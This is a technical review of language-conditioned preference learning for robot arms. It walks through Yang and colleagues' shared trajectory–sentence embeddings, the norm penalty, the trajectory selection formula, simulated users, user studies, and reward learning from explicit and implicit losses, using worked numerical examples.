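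The encoders will learn separate directions for "faster" and "higher" only if the data contain enough pairs in which the two properties differ, such as pairs where B is faster but lower. On those pairs, a vector for "faster" that leaned toward height would cause errors, and training would correct it. If the fast trajectories were nearly always low ones, the encoders could fail to distinguish the two properties and still have a small loss. Training the controllers with many different reward weights helps to avoid this, but some properties are hard to separate in any dataset. The arm can't lift the cube without approaching it, and one of the program's two measures of lifting success includes the distance to the cube, so "Lift the cube better" and "Move closer to the cube" will probably point in similar directions.

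### Why the vectors need a length limit

The alignment loss keeps falling as the dot product grows, so the optimizer can reduce it just by making the vectors longer. In the example above, multiplying both trajectory embeddings by ten raises the dot product from 0.4 to 4 and cuts the loss from 0.51 to 0.02, although the model has learned nothing more about speed. Yang and colleagues therefore add a penalty on length:

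norm penalty = a · [max(‖φA‖ − 1, 0) + max(‖φB‖ − 1, 0)] + b · (‖ψ‖ − 1)²

The double bars denote the length, or norm, of a vector. The loss does not penalize a trajectory embedding whose length is at most 1, and it pushes the length of a command embedding toward 1. The paper prints the last term as ‖ψ − 1‖², which, read literally, would pull every entry of every command embedding toward 1, and so all commands toward the same direction. The version above follows the paper's explanation of the term. Hirota and colleagues give the weights as a = 1 and b = 0.1 for both simulated arms.

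These limits and the equations imply a minimum loss, which Yang and colleagues don't discuss. If trajectory embeddings have a length of at most 1 and commands a length of exactly 1, the dot product can't exceed 2, so the probability can't exceed 0.88 and the loss can't fall below about 0.13. A pair reaches this minimum only if A and B lie at opposite ends of the allowed region, exactly in line with the command.

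No pair can do that for several commands at once. If A and B differ in all five Robosuite features, and the five commands describing the changes are at right angles to one another, the lowest possible average loss is about 0.34, which corresponds to a probability of 0.71 for each command. Even a model that always got the direction right would give probabilities well below 1, so the sigmoid's output isn't a reliable measure of confidence.

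The limits are also soft. With b = 0.1, stretching a command beyond length 1 adds only a small penalty. For a single pair at opposite ends of the region, the total loss is lowest when the command has a length of about 1.5, which brings the alignment loss down to 0.05. The penalty on trajectory embeddings is much stronger. For any pair that the model already gets right, lengthening them past 1 raises the total loss unless the command is more than twice its intended length.

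### How much faster is "faster"?

The alignment loss gives "faster" a direction but not a meaningful size. The sentence has the same vector whether B is 5% faster than A or twice as fast. A larger difference between the embeddings always gives a lower loss, so the optimizer spreads trajectories along the speed direction as far as the other pairs and the norm penalty allow. The result resembles a ranking by speed, in which a step of 0.1 doesn't correspond to a fixed difference in speed.

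Words such as "much" don't solve the problem. The original Meta-World sentences include "Make sure to go much faster, rather than slower", but it is in the same list as "Move faster", and Yang and colleagues describe no rule that reserves it for large differences. Bucker and colleagues' planar model learned to make larger changes for stronger wording because its target paths changed more when the wording was stronger.

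The norm penalty therefore sets the size of a command. The region for trajectory embeddings is 2 units wide, from −1 to 1, and a command is about 1 unit long. Adding "faster" to a trajectory moves it about half the width of the region, even if the speaker wanted only a slight change.

This often leads to a point where no trajectory lies. In the example, φA + ψ = (0.2, 0.5) + (1, 0) = (1.2, 0.5), which has a length of 1.3. With the second coordinate at 0.5, a trajectory can go no farther in the "faster" direction than about (0.87, 0.5). The sum stays inside the region only if the trajectory starts far enough toward the "slower" side. From (−0.6, 0.5), the same command leads to (0.4, 0.5), which is a possible embedding. If trajectories were spread evenly over the two-dimensional region, 39% of them would stay inside it after the command is added. In three dimensions the share would be 31%,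 and it keeps falling as dimensions are added. Real embeddings won't be spread evenly, so these figures only indicate how common the problem could be.

How much this matters depends on how the system uses the sum. A system that chooses among recorded trajectories can use the command's direction and ignore the exact endpoint. But to learn a person's reward function, Yang and colleagues score the point φA + ψ itself, which they call an imaginary trajectory. This is harmless with a linear reward, because adding the command changes the score by the same amount from every starting point. However, they use a neural network, which may give unreliable scores so far from any real trajectory.

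### Frozen and fine-tuned T5

Yang and colleagues use T5 to encode the sentences and train in two stages. They first freeze T5 and train only the trajectory encoder, then fine-tune both encoders together. They don't explain this order, but it's a common precaution. A new trajectory encoder starts with random weights, and adjusting T5 to match its early output could damage what T5 learned from text.

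To measure the result, they count how often the dot product ψ · (φB − φA) is positive on test triples.

| Test accuracy | Robosuite | Meta-World |
|---|---|---|
| T5 frozen throughout | 76.3% | 73.4% |
| Both encoders fine-tuned | 84.9% | 82.9% |

Guessing would be right about 50% of the time, since the dot product is either positive or negative. Fine-tuning removes a little over a third of the errors in each environment, leaving error rates of about one in seven for Robosuite and one in six for Meta-World.

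The gain is likely due to T5 having learned from text in which "faster" and "slower" occur in much the same contexts. Maurya and colleagues cite ExTraCT's analysis of LaTTe's failures, which found that embedding models often give similar vectors to sentences with similar words but opposite meanings. LaTTe used BERT, so the finding may not fully apply to T5, but the Meta-World sentences would be difficult for any encoder with this weakness.

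Such similarity would weaken the training signal. Suppose a frozen encoder gives "faster" and "slower" vectors of length 1 with a cosine of 0.9. The trajectory encoder can still distinguish the commands by placing differences in speed along the direction in which the two vectors differ. Each vector's component in that direction is only 0.22, so even the difference between two trajectories at opposite ends of the region would have a dot product of just 0.45 with the correct command, for a loss of 0.49. An unusual phrasing can then easily give the dot product the wrong sign. Fine-tuning can turn the two command vectors away from each other, which allows the loss to fall to 0.13.

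*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) also turns sentences into directions, using people's stated reasons for their preferences, but leaves the language model unchanged. The comparison therefore doesn't show that every method needs fine-tuning.

The size of the language encoder may matter less than its training. Tien and colleagues compared three sizes of BERT and got validation scores of 0.871, 0.862 and 0.861, from largest to smallest. These scores are average probabilities rather than shares of correct signs, so they aren't comparable with the later accuracies. Eight of the 110 validation sentences also appeared in the training set because GPT-3.5 had produced the same paraphrase twice. Even if the smallest model had scored 1 on those eight, its average on the rest would still be about 0.85, so the overlap can't explain much of the result. The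 similar scores suggest that short commands about five features don't require a large language model.

### What the accuracy can hide

Accuracy based only on the sign of the dot product doesn't reveal the problem with size, because a model gets the same score whether "faster" means a slight increase in speed or the largest possible one.

It is also a weak check on whether a command changes only the property it names. Suppose the second coordinate of the invented space represents height, and training produced (0.8, 0.6) for "faster" instead of (1, 0). The dot product for the example pair would be 0.26, which is positive and so still counts as correct, but a robot that followed this vector would also move higher. Such a vector produces errors only when the change in height outweighs the change in speed.

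Yang and colleagues don't break the accuracy down by feature, so the overall figure may also combine very different results. If four of the five Robosuite features had an accuracy of 94% and the fifth were at chance, the average would be 85%, close to the actual score. LaTTe showed such a gap in ExTraCT's re-test, where it did well on commands about a fixed direction but hardly better than chance on those about distance to an object.

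Some of the errors may matter little to a user, because the program labels one trajectory as faster even when the two speeds are almost the same. Breaking down the errors by the size of the difference between trajectories would show whether the model mostly fails on near ties or also misjudges obvious changes.

The results are less precise than the number of test triples suggests. The 45 test trajectories in Robosuite can form 990 pairs, each of which can be combined with sentences about five features. Because all of these triples come from the same 45 recordings, a few unusual trajectories can affect many of them. The two-point difference between Robosuite and Meta-World is too small to interpret. The benefit of fine-tuning is more convincing because it is larger and appears in both environments.

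### New sentences and trajectories, familiar features

Yang and colleagues held out both trajectories and sentences, so a model that had only memorized which sentence went with which pair would do no better than chance on this test.

It is less clear how new the test sentences are. Tien and colleagues split their original sentences into training and validation sets before asking GPT-3.5 for paraphrases. The November paper describes expanding the set of sentences first and splitting it afterwards. If the work followed that order, a test sentence such as "Travel at a quicker pace" could come from the same original as a sentence in the training set. The accuracy would then measure how well the model handles small variations in wording, which is easier than understanding a phrase from a new speaker.

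Neither the November paper nor the journal version describes a test with a held-out feature. Such a test could start from the public code repository for language-based preference learning from USC Lira Lab, the research group behind the method. An experimenter could remove all the sentences about height, train both encoders on the other four features, and check whether "Move higher" points from low trajectories to high ones.

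There are two reasons to expect poor results. Training would not have linked any sentence about height to a difference between trajectories, so the vector for "higher" would depend on what T5 had learned from text and on side effects of fine-tuning with other commands. The trajectory encoder also might not record height at all, since it would not have needed height to fit any training triple.

The original version of the method, by Tien and colleagues, partly protected against the second problem by using a reconstruction loss instead of the norm penalty. A decoder network rebuilt the whole trajectory from its embedding, and the loss was the squared distance between the rebuilt states and actions and the real ones. This trained the encoder to keep information that no sentence mentioned, although one averaged vector can hold only a rough summary of 500 steps. Yang and colleagues dropped this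 loss without explaining why. Their states include camera images, which are much harder to rebuild than the 65 numbers per step in the earlier version.

The model has the same difficulty with objects as with features, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it can't handle new ones. In Robosuite, "farther from the cube" and "farther from the bottle" are separate directions that the encoders learn from separate sentences. The system has no general "farther from" command that it could apply to a new object such as a laptop. LaTTe could do this, at least in principle, because it used CLIP and object positions. Yang and colleagues instead propose widening the training data by using image annotations to generate sentences about every object in the scene. This would help with any annotated object, but a robot in a new kitchen could still encounter one that its training data didn't include.

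## 2024: Improving a trajectory one command at a time

The simplest use of the trained space is to correct a motion step by step. The robot shows a trajectory, the person gives a command, and the robot switches to a trajectory that differs from the first in the requested way. In Yang and colleagues' method, the robot chooses from a fixed set of recorded trajectories, whereas Bucker and colleagues' transformers generate a new trajectory for every command.

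Searching a fixed set takes little computation because the trajectory encoder can process all the candidates in advance. Each new command then needs one pass through the sentence encoder and a short calculation per candidate. An engineer can also check every candidate for collisions beforehand. However, the robot can only repeat motions from the set, and a recording may become useless if someone moves the cup.

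Yang and colleagues note that reinforcement learning or model-predictive control, which plans a short stretch of motion at a time, could search beyond the set but would need more computation. A planner would also have to predict the camera images for each motion it considered, because their trajectory encoder takes those images as input.

### The selection formula

Let φ be the embedding of the current trajectory, φ′ that of a candidate and ψ that of the command. The robot picks the candidate with the highest

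score = ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖φ′‖ ‖φ‖)

The numerator is the dot product from the alignment loss. Yang and colleagues call the whole score cosine similarity, but the cosine between the command and the change would be

cosine = ψ · (φ′ − φ) / (‖ψ‖ ‖φ′ − φ‖)

The printed formula divides by the lengths of the two trajectory embeddings instead of the length of their difference, which can change which candidate wins. In the same invented two-dimensional space, the first coordinate is speed and the second is distance from the cup. The current trajectory is at (0.2, 0.5), and the command "faster" is (1, 0).

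| Candidate | Dot product | Printed score | Cosine | Distance to φ + ψ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0) | 0.30 | 1.11 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.40 | 1.03 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| (0.21, 0.5) | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| (0.7, −0.6) | 0.50 | 1.01 | 0.41 | 1.21 |

Someone who asked for more speed would probably choose (0.6, 0.4), which is clearly faster and keeps most of the distance from the cup. The printed score is higher for (0.5, 0), which gains less speed and loses the whole 0.5 on the cup coordinate. The cosine ranks (0.6, 0.4) higher, at 0.97 against 0.51. The value of 1.11 also confirms that the printed score isn't a cosine, since a cosine can't exceed 1.

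The candidate (0.5, 0) ranks first because its embedding is short. The length of φ is the same for every candidate, so it doesn't affect the ranking, but dividing by the length of φ′ raises the scores of candidates near the origin. The effect can be much larger when the robot starts from a slow trajectory, which is when people are most likely to say "faster". From (−0.6, 0.5), a candidate at (0.4, 0.5) would be a perfect match, much faster and just as far from the cup. The printed formula gives it a score of 2.0, but gives 9.0 to a candidate at (0.1, 0), which is slower than that and closer to the cup.

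We learn little about a trajectory from how close its embedding is to the origin. The alignment loss depends only on differences between trajectory embeddings, so adding the same vector to all of them leaves it unchanged, and the norm penalty only keeps them from being too long. In the first example, subtracting 0.5 from every cup coordinate preserves all the differences but puts the better candidate ahead under the printed score, 3.3 to 2.1. The robot's choice under that score would therefore depend on the arbitrary position of the origin.

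The formula may be a misprint, though it also appears in the earlier workshop paper by Tien and colleagues, and Hirota and colleagues reprinted it unchanged in the journal version. All three papers describe the score in words as cosine similarity, so it is unclear from the papers which calculation produced the results. Checking the score in USC Lira Lab's public code would be a sensible first step for anyone repeating the experiments.

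The true cosine also has a weakness, because it ignores the size of the change. In the table it is highest for (0.21, 0.5), a trajectory that hardly anyone could tell from the current one. The plain dot product gives large changes too much weight. It is highest for (0.7, −0.6), which is the fastest candidate but passes much closer to the cup.

A fourth option is to choose the candidate nearest to φ + ψ, which here is (0.6, 0.4). This rewards movement in the requested direction and penalizes other changes. But it depends on the length of ψ, which doesn't reflect how large a change the speaker wants.

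### Fifteen commands from a synthetic human

Yang and colleagues tested the method in both simulated environments, Robosuite and Meta-World. In each run, a synthetic human gave 15 commands, and the robot changed its trajectory after each one. They repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

The synthetic human knows the best trajectory under its own feature weights. For each feature i, it computes how much reward the robot would gain by matching the best trajectory on that feature alone:

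gainᵢ = wᵢ (θ*ᵢ − θᵢ)

Here θᵢ is the feature's total over the current trajectory and θ*ᵢ its total over the best one. The program then picks a feature at random, with probabilities proportional to e raised to each gain, and outputs one of the sentences about that feature. For example, suppose a person's weights are 0.5 for speed and 2 for clearance from the cup, and the best trajectory is one unit higher on both features. The gains are then 0.5 and 2, so the program outputs a request for more speed 18% of the time and for more clearance 82%.

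In both environments, the average reward rose over successive commands but stayed below that of the best trajectories. The rise shows that the learned directions are useful for more than classifying pairs of trajectories. It's harder to say how useful they are, because Yang and colleagues don't compare the method with a robot that ignores the command and switches to a random trajectory. Such a robot would also improve on average if it started from a poor enough trajectory.

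This matters even more for the workshop version of the experiment, in which Tien and colleagues started each run from the worst trajectory in a validation set of 22, so any switch would either improve on it or tie it. They also tried a noiseless synthetic human that always named the feature with the largest gap, and the reward rose faster than with a noisy one. A robot that ignored the commands would not show this difference, so the difference is better evidence than the improvement alone that the commands guided the choice.

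Tien and colleagues expected that following the latest command might sacrifice other features and lower the reward, but they saw no sign of this and suggested that the small set was the reason. Whether a larger set would make such losses more common depends on the selection rule. With the true cosine, more candidates mean a closer match to the command and usually smaller side effects. With the dot product, a larger set offers more extreme candidates, such as a very fast trajectory that passes right beside the cup. Gains in other runs can also hide individual losses in a curve averaged over 100 runs.

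### Going in circles

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap below the optimum to each step using only the latest command. The robot can get stuck in a loop between trajectories that are good but not the best. Hirota and colleagues call the steps "memoryless".

A set of three trajectories is enough to produce such a loop. Suppose that a person values speed and distance from the cup equally, so that the reward is the sum of the two coordinates:

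| Trajectory | Speed | Distance from the cup | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Distant | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

The robot starts with the fast trajectory, and the person says "farther from the cup", or (0, 1). The printed score is 1.08 for the distant trajectory and 0.73 for the balanced one, so the robot switches to the distant one. That trajectory is too slow, so the person says "faster". The scores are the same with the coordinates swapped, so the robot returns to the fast trajectory. After 15 commands, the robot has alternated between the fast and distant trajectories and never shown the balanced one, which the person would have liked best.

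Each choice makes sense as a response to one command. A robot that considered both commands could work out that the person cares about speed and distance, which is the reason for learning a reward function from the whole history of commands.

The loop also depends on the selection rule. With the true cosine, the balanced trajectory scores 0.93 after the first command and the distant one scores 0.71, so the robot finds the best trajectory immediately. Selecting by the cosine never lowers the reward before the robot reaches the best trajectory, provided there are only two features, the embeddings match them exactly and the synthetic human is noiseless.

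With three or more features, that guarantee no longer holds. Suppose the person weights three features equally, and the best trajectory is 0.4 better on speed and 0.3 better on each of the other two, which gives it a cosine of 0.69 with "faster". Another trajectory is also 0.4 better on speed but 0.25 worse on each of the others. Its cosine is 0.75, so the robot picks it and the reward falls by 0.1. This could happen in both Meta-World, which has three features, and Robosuite, which has five.

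Part of the gap may also come from the synthetic human. When the robot reaches the best trajectory, every gain is zero, so the program chooses among the features with equal probability and still produces a command. Yang and colleagues describe no rule for ending a run early. In the example, another "faster" command would move the robot from the balanced trajectory to the fast one, the only candidate with more speed. The next command, "farther from the cup", would bring it back under the true cosine, and the loop would continue. A real person would stop at the balanced trajectory. In the simulation, the robot could avoid the problem by keeping the best trajectory once it found it.

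### Ten people and a spoon

In Yang and colleagues' first user study, people could stop when they were satisfied. The robot was a WidowX 250, a small arm with six joints and a gripper. It stood in front of a kitchen set where a spoon hung on the wall above a pan on the stove, and it had to pick up the spoon without passing over the pan.

Yang and colleagues trained a new shared space for this scene with 321 recorded trajectories and 496 sentences, which they divided into training, validation and test sets. The sentences covered speed, distance from the pan and success at picking up the spoon. For the study, they recorded another 32 trajectories as candidates.

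Ten participants each watched a poor trajectory and typed a command, and the robot then performed the candidate with the highest score. Participants kept giving commands until they were satisfied or had given ten. Afterwards, they rated from 1 to 5 their satisfaction, how quickly the robot adapted and how its learning affected their experience.

The ratings for experience and speed of adaptation were consistently positive, but the distribution of commands needed per person had two peaks. Yang and colleagues suspect that the 32 trajectories didn't include what some participants wanted.

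This explanation is plausible because 32 trajectories can't cover many combinations of three features. Three levels of each feature make 27 combinations, and four levels make 64. A person who wants the arm to move slightly faster, with the same grasp and the same distance from the pan, may find that no candidate fits. More commands can't help, so the person has to accept a compromise or keep giving commands until the limit.

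But loops could produce the same pattern. People whose first few commands led to a good trajectory would finish early, while those who ran into a loop would need many more commands. A larger set would help with missing trajectories, while a memory of earlier commands would help with loops. Recording how often the robot repeated a trajectory would help to tell the two explanations apart. Participants may also have differed in how strict they were, and with only ten people, two peaks can easily arise by chance.

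The study had no comparison condition, so the positive ratings don't show how much the commands contributed. Suppose a person would have accepted four of the 31 trajectories other than the first. A robot that ignored the commands and showed ten of the 31 at random would include at least one acceptable trajectory 81% of the time. Counting the commands people needed with random selection would have shown how much faster they reached an acceptable trajectory with the learned space.

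The study is also a limited test of new language. Participants typed their own sentences, but the instructions gave "avoid the pan better" as an example and told them to aim for a successful grasp that avoided the pan. They could also adjust the speed to their liking. The training sentences cover the same three features (grasp success, pan avoidance and speed), so participants had little reason to ask about anything else, such as the tilt of the spoon or the noise of the arm.

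## 2024: Learning a person's reward function from comparative commands

A robot that follows only the latest command can switch back and forth between a fast trajectory and one far from the cup, and never try the balanced one. Yang and colleagues instead fit a reward function to all the commands a person has given. In this example, the person asked once for more distance and once for more speed, so the fitted reward gives the two properties equal weight. The balanced trajectory then scores highest, and the robot finds it after two commands.

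The robot shows a series of recorded trajectories, and the person gives one command about each. The robot picks these trajectories at random, so the next one may not follow the command. At this stage the robot is learning what the person wants, and it can look for the best trajectory later. The reward function r is a neural network that takes a point in the shared latent space and returns a score.

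### Two kinds of preference in one command

The Bradley–Terry model needs pairs, but here the person watches only one trajectory. Tien and colleagues had already proposed filling the gap with an imaginary trajectory at φ + ψ, which the learner would treat as preferred to the real one at φ. Yang and colleagues carried out this plan. The probability of the preference is

P(φ + ψ preferred to φ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(φ + ψ) − r(φ)))

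and the explicit loss for one command is

explicit loss = −log P(φ + ψ preferred to φ)

Tien and colleagues also wrote that efficient learning would require a model of how people choose which feature to comment on. Yang and colleagues' model is simple: a person who could have said anything probably asked for the change that would help most. The imagined point should therefore also beat the points that other commands would have produced. The program samples k other sentences from a collection, with embeddings ψ′₁ to ψ′ₖ, and computes

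implicit loss = −(1/k) · Σⱼ log P(φ + ψ preferred to φ + ψ′ⱼ)

Training minimizes the sum of the two losses, averaged over all the commands so far. The journal version adds an adjustable weight to the implicit part.

In an invented example, the first coordinate of the space is speed and the second is distance from the cup. The robot shows a trajectory at (0.2, 0.5), and the person says "farther from the cup", which is at (0, 1). The program samples two other commands, "faster" at (1, 0) and "closer to the cup" at (0, −1). The reward is linear to keep the arithmetic short. The robot starts with weights of 0.5 for speed and 0.2 for distance, while the person's real weights are 0.5 and 2.

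| The point (0.2, 1.5) against | Probability, robot's weights | Loss | Probability, person's weights | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 0.5), the trajectory shown | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| (1.2, 0.5), from "faster" | 0.43 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| (0.2, −0.5), from "closer to the cup" | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

The first row is the explicit loss, and the average of the other two is the implicit loss. The total is 1.28 with the robot's weights and 0.24 with the person's, so training moves the robot toward the person's weights. The robot's weights were already correct on the explicit comparison because the weight on distance was positive. They were wrong only on the comparison with "faster", which they predicted the person would want more.

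The explicit part of this command shows only that the weight on distance is positive, which is true of half of all possible directions for the weights. If "farther from the cup" was the best of the four available commands, the weight on distance must also be larger than the absolute value of the weight on speed, which is true of only a quarter of the directions. With five features and ten commands at right angles or opposite to one another, the share would be a tenth. A noiseless choice among ten commands therefore provides 3.3 bits of information, but the explicit loss uses only one bit.

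The implicit part also provides information about trade-offs, which is a strength of comparing trajectories. Tien and colleagues describe a person who wants a robot to move quickly and keep away from fragile objects. If one trajectory is fast but close to the objects and the other is slow but far from them, the person has to decide which matters more. Tien and colleagues present this as a burden on the user, but the robot can learn from the answer how the person trades speed against distance, which a reward function has to get right. "Farther from the cup" contains no such information unless the learner also considers what the person could have said instead.

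### Commands the speaker never considered

People don't always ask for the most valuable change. They may comment on whatever they noticed first, or repeat an example from the instructions. If a person doesn't say "move lower", the implicit loss counts this as evidence that lowering the arm would help less than the change they asked for, even if they never considered the arm's height.

The explicit part is safer in this respect. A person who says "faster" almost certainly wants more speed, even if something else would have helped more. A developer who doubts that users consider all the alternatives could reduce the weight on the implicit loss, but learning about trade-offs would then be slower.

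### A linear reward ignores what the robot showed

Two further consequences follow from the equations, although Yang and colleagues don't discuss them. Suppose that the reward is linear in the embedding, so that r(φ) = v · φ for some list of weights v. The differences in the two losses become

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ) = v · ψ

r(φ + ψ) − r(φ + ψ′) = v · (ψ − ψ′)

The starting trajectory φ cancels out of both, so the robot learns the same thing from "faster" whether it was crawling or already moving quickly.

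This can cause errors in the implicit part. For example, the person with weights of 0.5 for speed and 2 for distance might see a trajectory that is 2 units slower than the best available one and 0.2 units closer to the cup. Matching the best trajectory's speed would gain 1.0 points of reward, and matching its distance would gain 0.4. The person therefore says "faster", and a linear learner treats this as evidence that speed has the larger weight. Showing varied trajectories reduces the problem, because the person will ask for more distance when the arm passes close to the cup.

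The other consequence is that someone who wants a middle speed can look to the robot like someone who doesn't care about speed. They say "faster" about slow trajectories and "slower" about fast ones. If the embeddings of these commands are exact opposites and the person gives them equally often, the evidence cancels out and the weight on speed ends up at zero.

An uneven mix of trajectories makes this worse. If 70% of the trajectories shown are too slow, 70% of the speed commands will be "faster". For commands of length 1, the explicit loss is then lowest at a weight of log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, so the robot favours the fastest trajectory available. The learned preference reflects which trajectories the robot showed, and more feedback in the same proportions will not correct it.

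A neural network can avoid the cancellation because its score can rise with speed up to a point and then fall. This is a good reason to use a network instead of a linear reward, as Yang and colleagues did. But whether the network learns a middle speed also depends on the length of the command embeddings, which training pushes toward 1.

Suppose speed runs from −1 to 1, the person's ideal is 0, and every command is 1 unit long. When the robot shows a trajectory at −0.3, the person says "faster" and the imagined point lies at 0.7. The explicit loss trains the network to score 0.7 above −0.3, although −0.3 is closer to the ideal. When the robot shows a trajectory at 0.7, the person says "slower", and the loss trains the network to score −0.3 above 0.7. Every speed in this range can be paired this way with one on the other side of the ideal, so if the robot shows all speeds equally often, the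 explicit evidence cancels again.

The implicit part helps a little. After "faster" at −0.3, it can rank 0.7 above −1.3, the point that "slower" would have produced. This discourages extreme speeds, but −1.3 is beyond any real trajectory in the example, so the comparison still doesn't determine how the score varies among the speeds the robot can use.

Shorter steps would work better. If the learner multiplied each command by 0.2, "faster" would move the point from −0.3 to −0.1 and "slower" would move it from 0.7 to 0.5. The person would welcome both changes. A step would make the speed worse only if the trajectory were already within 0.1 of the ideal.

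### Paraphrases among the rejected commands

The implicit loss requires only that each sampled sentence differ from the one the person gave. Yang and colleagues' original Robosuite list has separate entries for "Move farther from the cube" and "Move further from the cube". If a person gives one and the program samples the other, the learner is trained as if the person preferred the given change to the sampled one, though the two are the same.

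This should happen often. If the 629 Robosuite sentences divide evenly over five features and two directions, each group has about 63, and roughly one in ten of the sampled sentences will be a paraphrase of the command. With the same even split, the share is about one in six for both Meta-World, which has 660 sentences over three features, and the real kitchen scene, which has 496 sentences over three features.

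Most of these pairs probably do little harm. If the sentence encoder has learned that two sentences mean the same thing, their embeddings are nearly identical, and so are the two imagined points. Changing the reward function then hardly changes the comparison, so the pair adds a nearly constant 0.69 to the average and wastes a sample.

A paraphrase with a somewhat different embedding does more damage. Suppose that "move faster" is (1, 0) in the invented space, while "increase the pace" is (0.8, 0.3) because the encoder has wrongly linked it to distance from the cup. If a person says "move faster" when the program samples "increase the pace", the learner treats the difference, (0.2, −0.3), as evidence that the person likes speed and dislikes distance from the cup. These errors would cancel over time if people chose between the two phrases at random, but someone who always says "move faster"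 out of habit would give the robot the same false evidence every time.

An easy remedy is to skip any sampled sentence whose cosine similarity with the person's command exceeds a threshold. The paper doesn't mention this filter, so anyone reproducing the experiments should check whether USC Lira Lab's public code includes one.

### A synthetic human with a familiar vocabulary

Yang and colleagues first tested reward learning in Robosuite and Meta-World, with the same kind of synthetic human that had corrected trajectories step by step. The synthetic human's formula selects only the feature to comment on, and the paper doesn't specify how it then chooses between, say, "higher" and "lower". Presumably it chooses whichever would bring the trajectory closer to the best one.

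The program words each command by picking a random sentence about the chosen feature from the collection that supplied the encoders' training sentences. Unless it picks only from the test sentences, which the paper doesn't mention, about three quarters of the simulated commands use sentences that the encoders were trained on.

The simulations are therefore a weak test of language understanding. They measure how quickly a robot can learn preferences from mostly familiar commands about features its encoders have learned to represent. A real user's unfamiliar phrasing would sometimes produce a command vector that points the wrong way, and the reward learner would treat the error as a real preference.

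The program also can't test for the problem with middle speeds. Its reward always rises or falls steadily with each feature, so no synthetic human prefers a middle speed to both faster and slower ones.

Choosing the wording at random also hides the effect of habits in phrasing. A program that always used the same sentence for a given request would better test whether paraphrases bias the learned reward.

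### Faster learning than with comparisons

As a baseline, Yang and colleagues trained a reward function on preference comparisons. For each query, the synthetic human saw two trajectories and chose between them with probabilities computed from their true rewards using the Bradley–Terry model.

This arrangement gives the comparison method one advantage, because its learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model, which the synthetic human follows exactly. The command learner's assumptions are only approximately right, because they assume a step of fixed length from the current trajectory, whereas the synthetic human uses the whole remaining gap to the best trajectory.

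However, the synthetic human's commands, unlike its comparison answers, are based on knowledge of the best trajectory. This includes, for example, whether the arm can move faster and still lift the cube. A real person may ask for more speed without knowing that the arm would then drop the cube.

Yang and colleagues used two measures of success. The first is the cross-entropy between the preferences that follow from the true reward and those that follow from the learned one. If the true reward gives a probability p that trajectory A is better than B, and the learned reward gives q, the cross-entropy for this pair is

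−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

Lower scores are better, but even a perfect learner doesn't reach zero. If B's true reward is 2 points higher than A's, p is 0.12. A learner with no information about the reward gives q = 0.50 and scores 0.69, while one that matches the true reward scores 0.37. A learner that doubles the true rewards scores 0.49, although it ranks every trajectory correctly. The measure therefore penalizes errors in scale as well as in ranking.

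The second measure is closer to what a user would notice. The robot picks the trajectory in the test set with the highest learned reward, and Yang and colleagues look up its true reward, on a scale from 0 to 1. Errors among mediocre trajectories don't affect this measure, but a small error among the best ones can change which trajectory the robot picks.

In each environment, they simulated three people with random weights and repeated each run with three random seeds. Cross-entropy fell faster with commands than with comparisons in both environments. The true reward of the chosen trajectory also reached 1 sooner with commands, especially in Meta-World.

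The journal version repeats the experiment with five synthetic humans for Robosuite and again finds that commands work better than comparisons. It also reports an odd result when learning from comparisons in both environments: cross-entropy kept improving while the true reward of the chosen trajectory got worse. So a reward function can get better at predicting choices between ordinary pairs while getting worse at identifying the best trajectory, which matters more for a robot that will perform only its top choice.

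The curves may understate the advantage of commands because they are plotted by number of queries rather than trajectories watched. After ten queries, a user of the comparison method has watched 20 trajectories, twice as many as a user who gives commands.

The curves do not include the work of preparing the shared space, however. Someone has to supply sentences and labelled trajectory pairs before the first user can give a command. A comparison method can start without any language data, although it would then need another way to represent trajectories. The gain in speed is most valuable when many people use the same robot for the same task, since they can share the encoders.

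### What each loss contributes

Yang and colleagues also trained reward functions with only the explicit loss and with only the implicit loss. Using both losses together did better on both measures than using either one alone.

It makes sense that the explicit loss alone would do worse, because it uses the direction of the request but ignores that the person chose it over other commands. It is less obvious why adding the explicit loss improves on the implicit loss alone. If the person prefers "farther from the cup" to every other command, they also prefer it to "closer to the cup", so they must want more distance. With a linear reward, the robot would eventually learn from the implicit comparisons everything it learns from the explicit ones.

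The neural network may explain this result. The implicit loss compares imagined points only with one another, and many of them may lie where there are no real trajectories. The explicit loss includes a real trajectory in every comparison, so it helps determine how the network scores motions the robot can perform. Sampling also plays a part, because only about one in ten random Robosuite sentences means the opposite of the command, whereas the explicit loss uses the direction of the request every time.

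The experiment doesn't separate these explanations. Repeating it with a linear reward would help, because real and imagined points then give the same information. If the explicit loss still improved the results, it would probably be because it makes better use of a small number of commands.

### Twenty commands and twenty comparisons

The second user study used the same kitchen scene as the first. Ten people tried both methods, with 20 queries each. Five started with commands and five with comparisons, so that practice or fatigue would not consistently favour one method.

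For each query, the robot showed random trajectories from the set of 32. After every five queries, it showed the trajectory with the highest learned reward, and the participant rated it from 1 to 5. At the end, participants also rated how fast the robot adapted, whether they noticed it learning, and how its learning affected their experience and trust.

Commands scored higher on all of these questions, by 23.9% on average. If comparisons had averaged 3.0, commands would have averaged 3.7. The difference in points would be more informative, because the percentage depends on where the scale starts. The answers also measure impressions, and participants knew which method they were using. People who have typed "avoid the pan better" may feel that the robot is listening even when its choices haven't improved.

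The ratings of the trajectories themselves are better evidence of learning. Yang and colleagues measured the area under each method's rating curve, which is larger when ratings are high throughout the session rather than only at the end. The curve joins four ratings with straight lines, so each of the two middle ratings counts twice as much as the first or last. The area was statistically significantly larger for commands (p < 0.05).

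A query took 11.3% less time on average with commands, including the time to type. That is a small saving given that participants watched half as many trajectories. Typing and deciding what to say must have used up much of the time they saved by watching less, so spoken commands might save more.

Response times also varied more with commands. Yang and colleagues attribute this to thinking time, which depended on the trajectory. The journal version adds that several people typed long sentences. Such sentences may contain more than one request or refer to only part of the motion, but the method reduces each to a single vector for the whole trajectory. In *From Words To Rewards*, Martín-Urcelay, Krause and Ramponi instead use a large language model to translate free text into labels for individual states, which could preserve more of a long comment's meaning.

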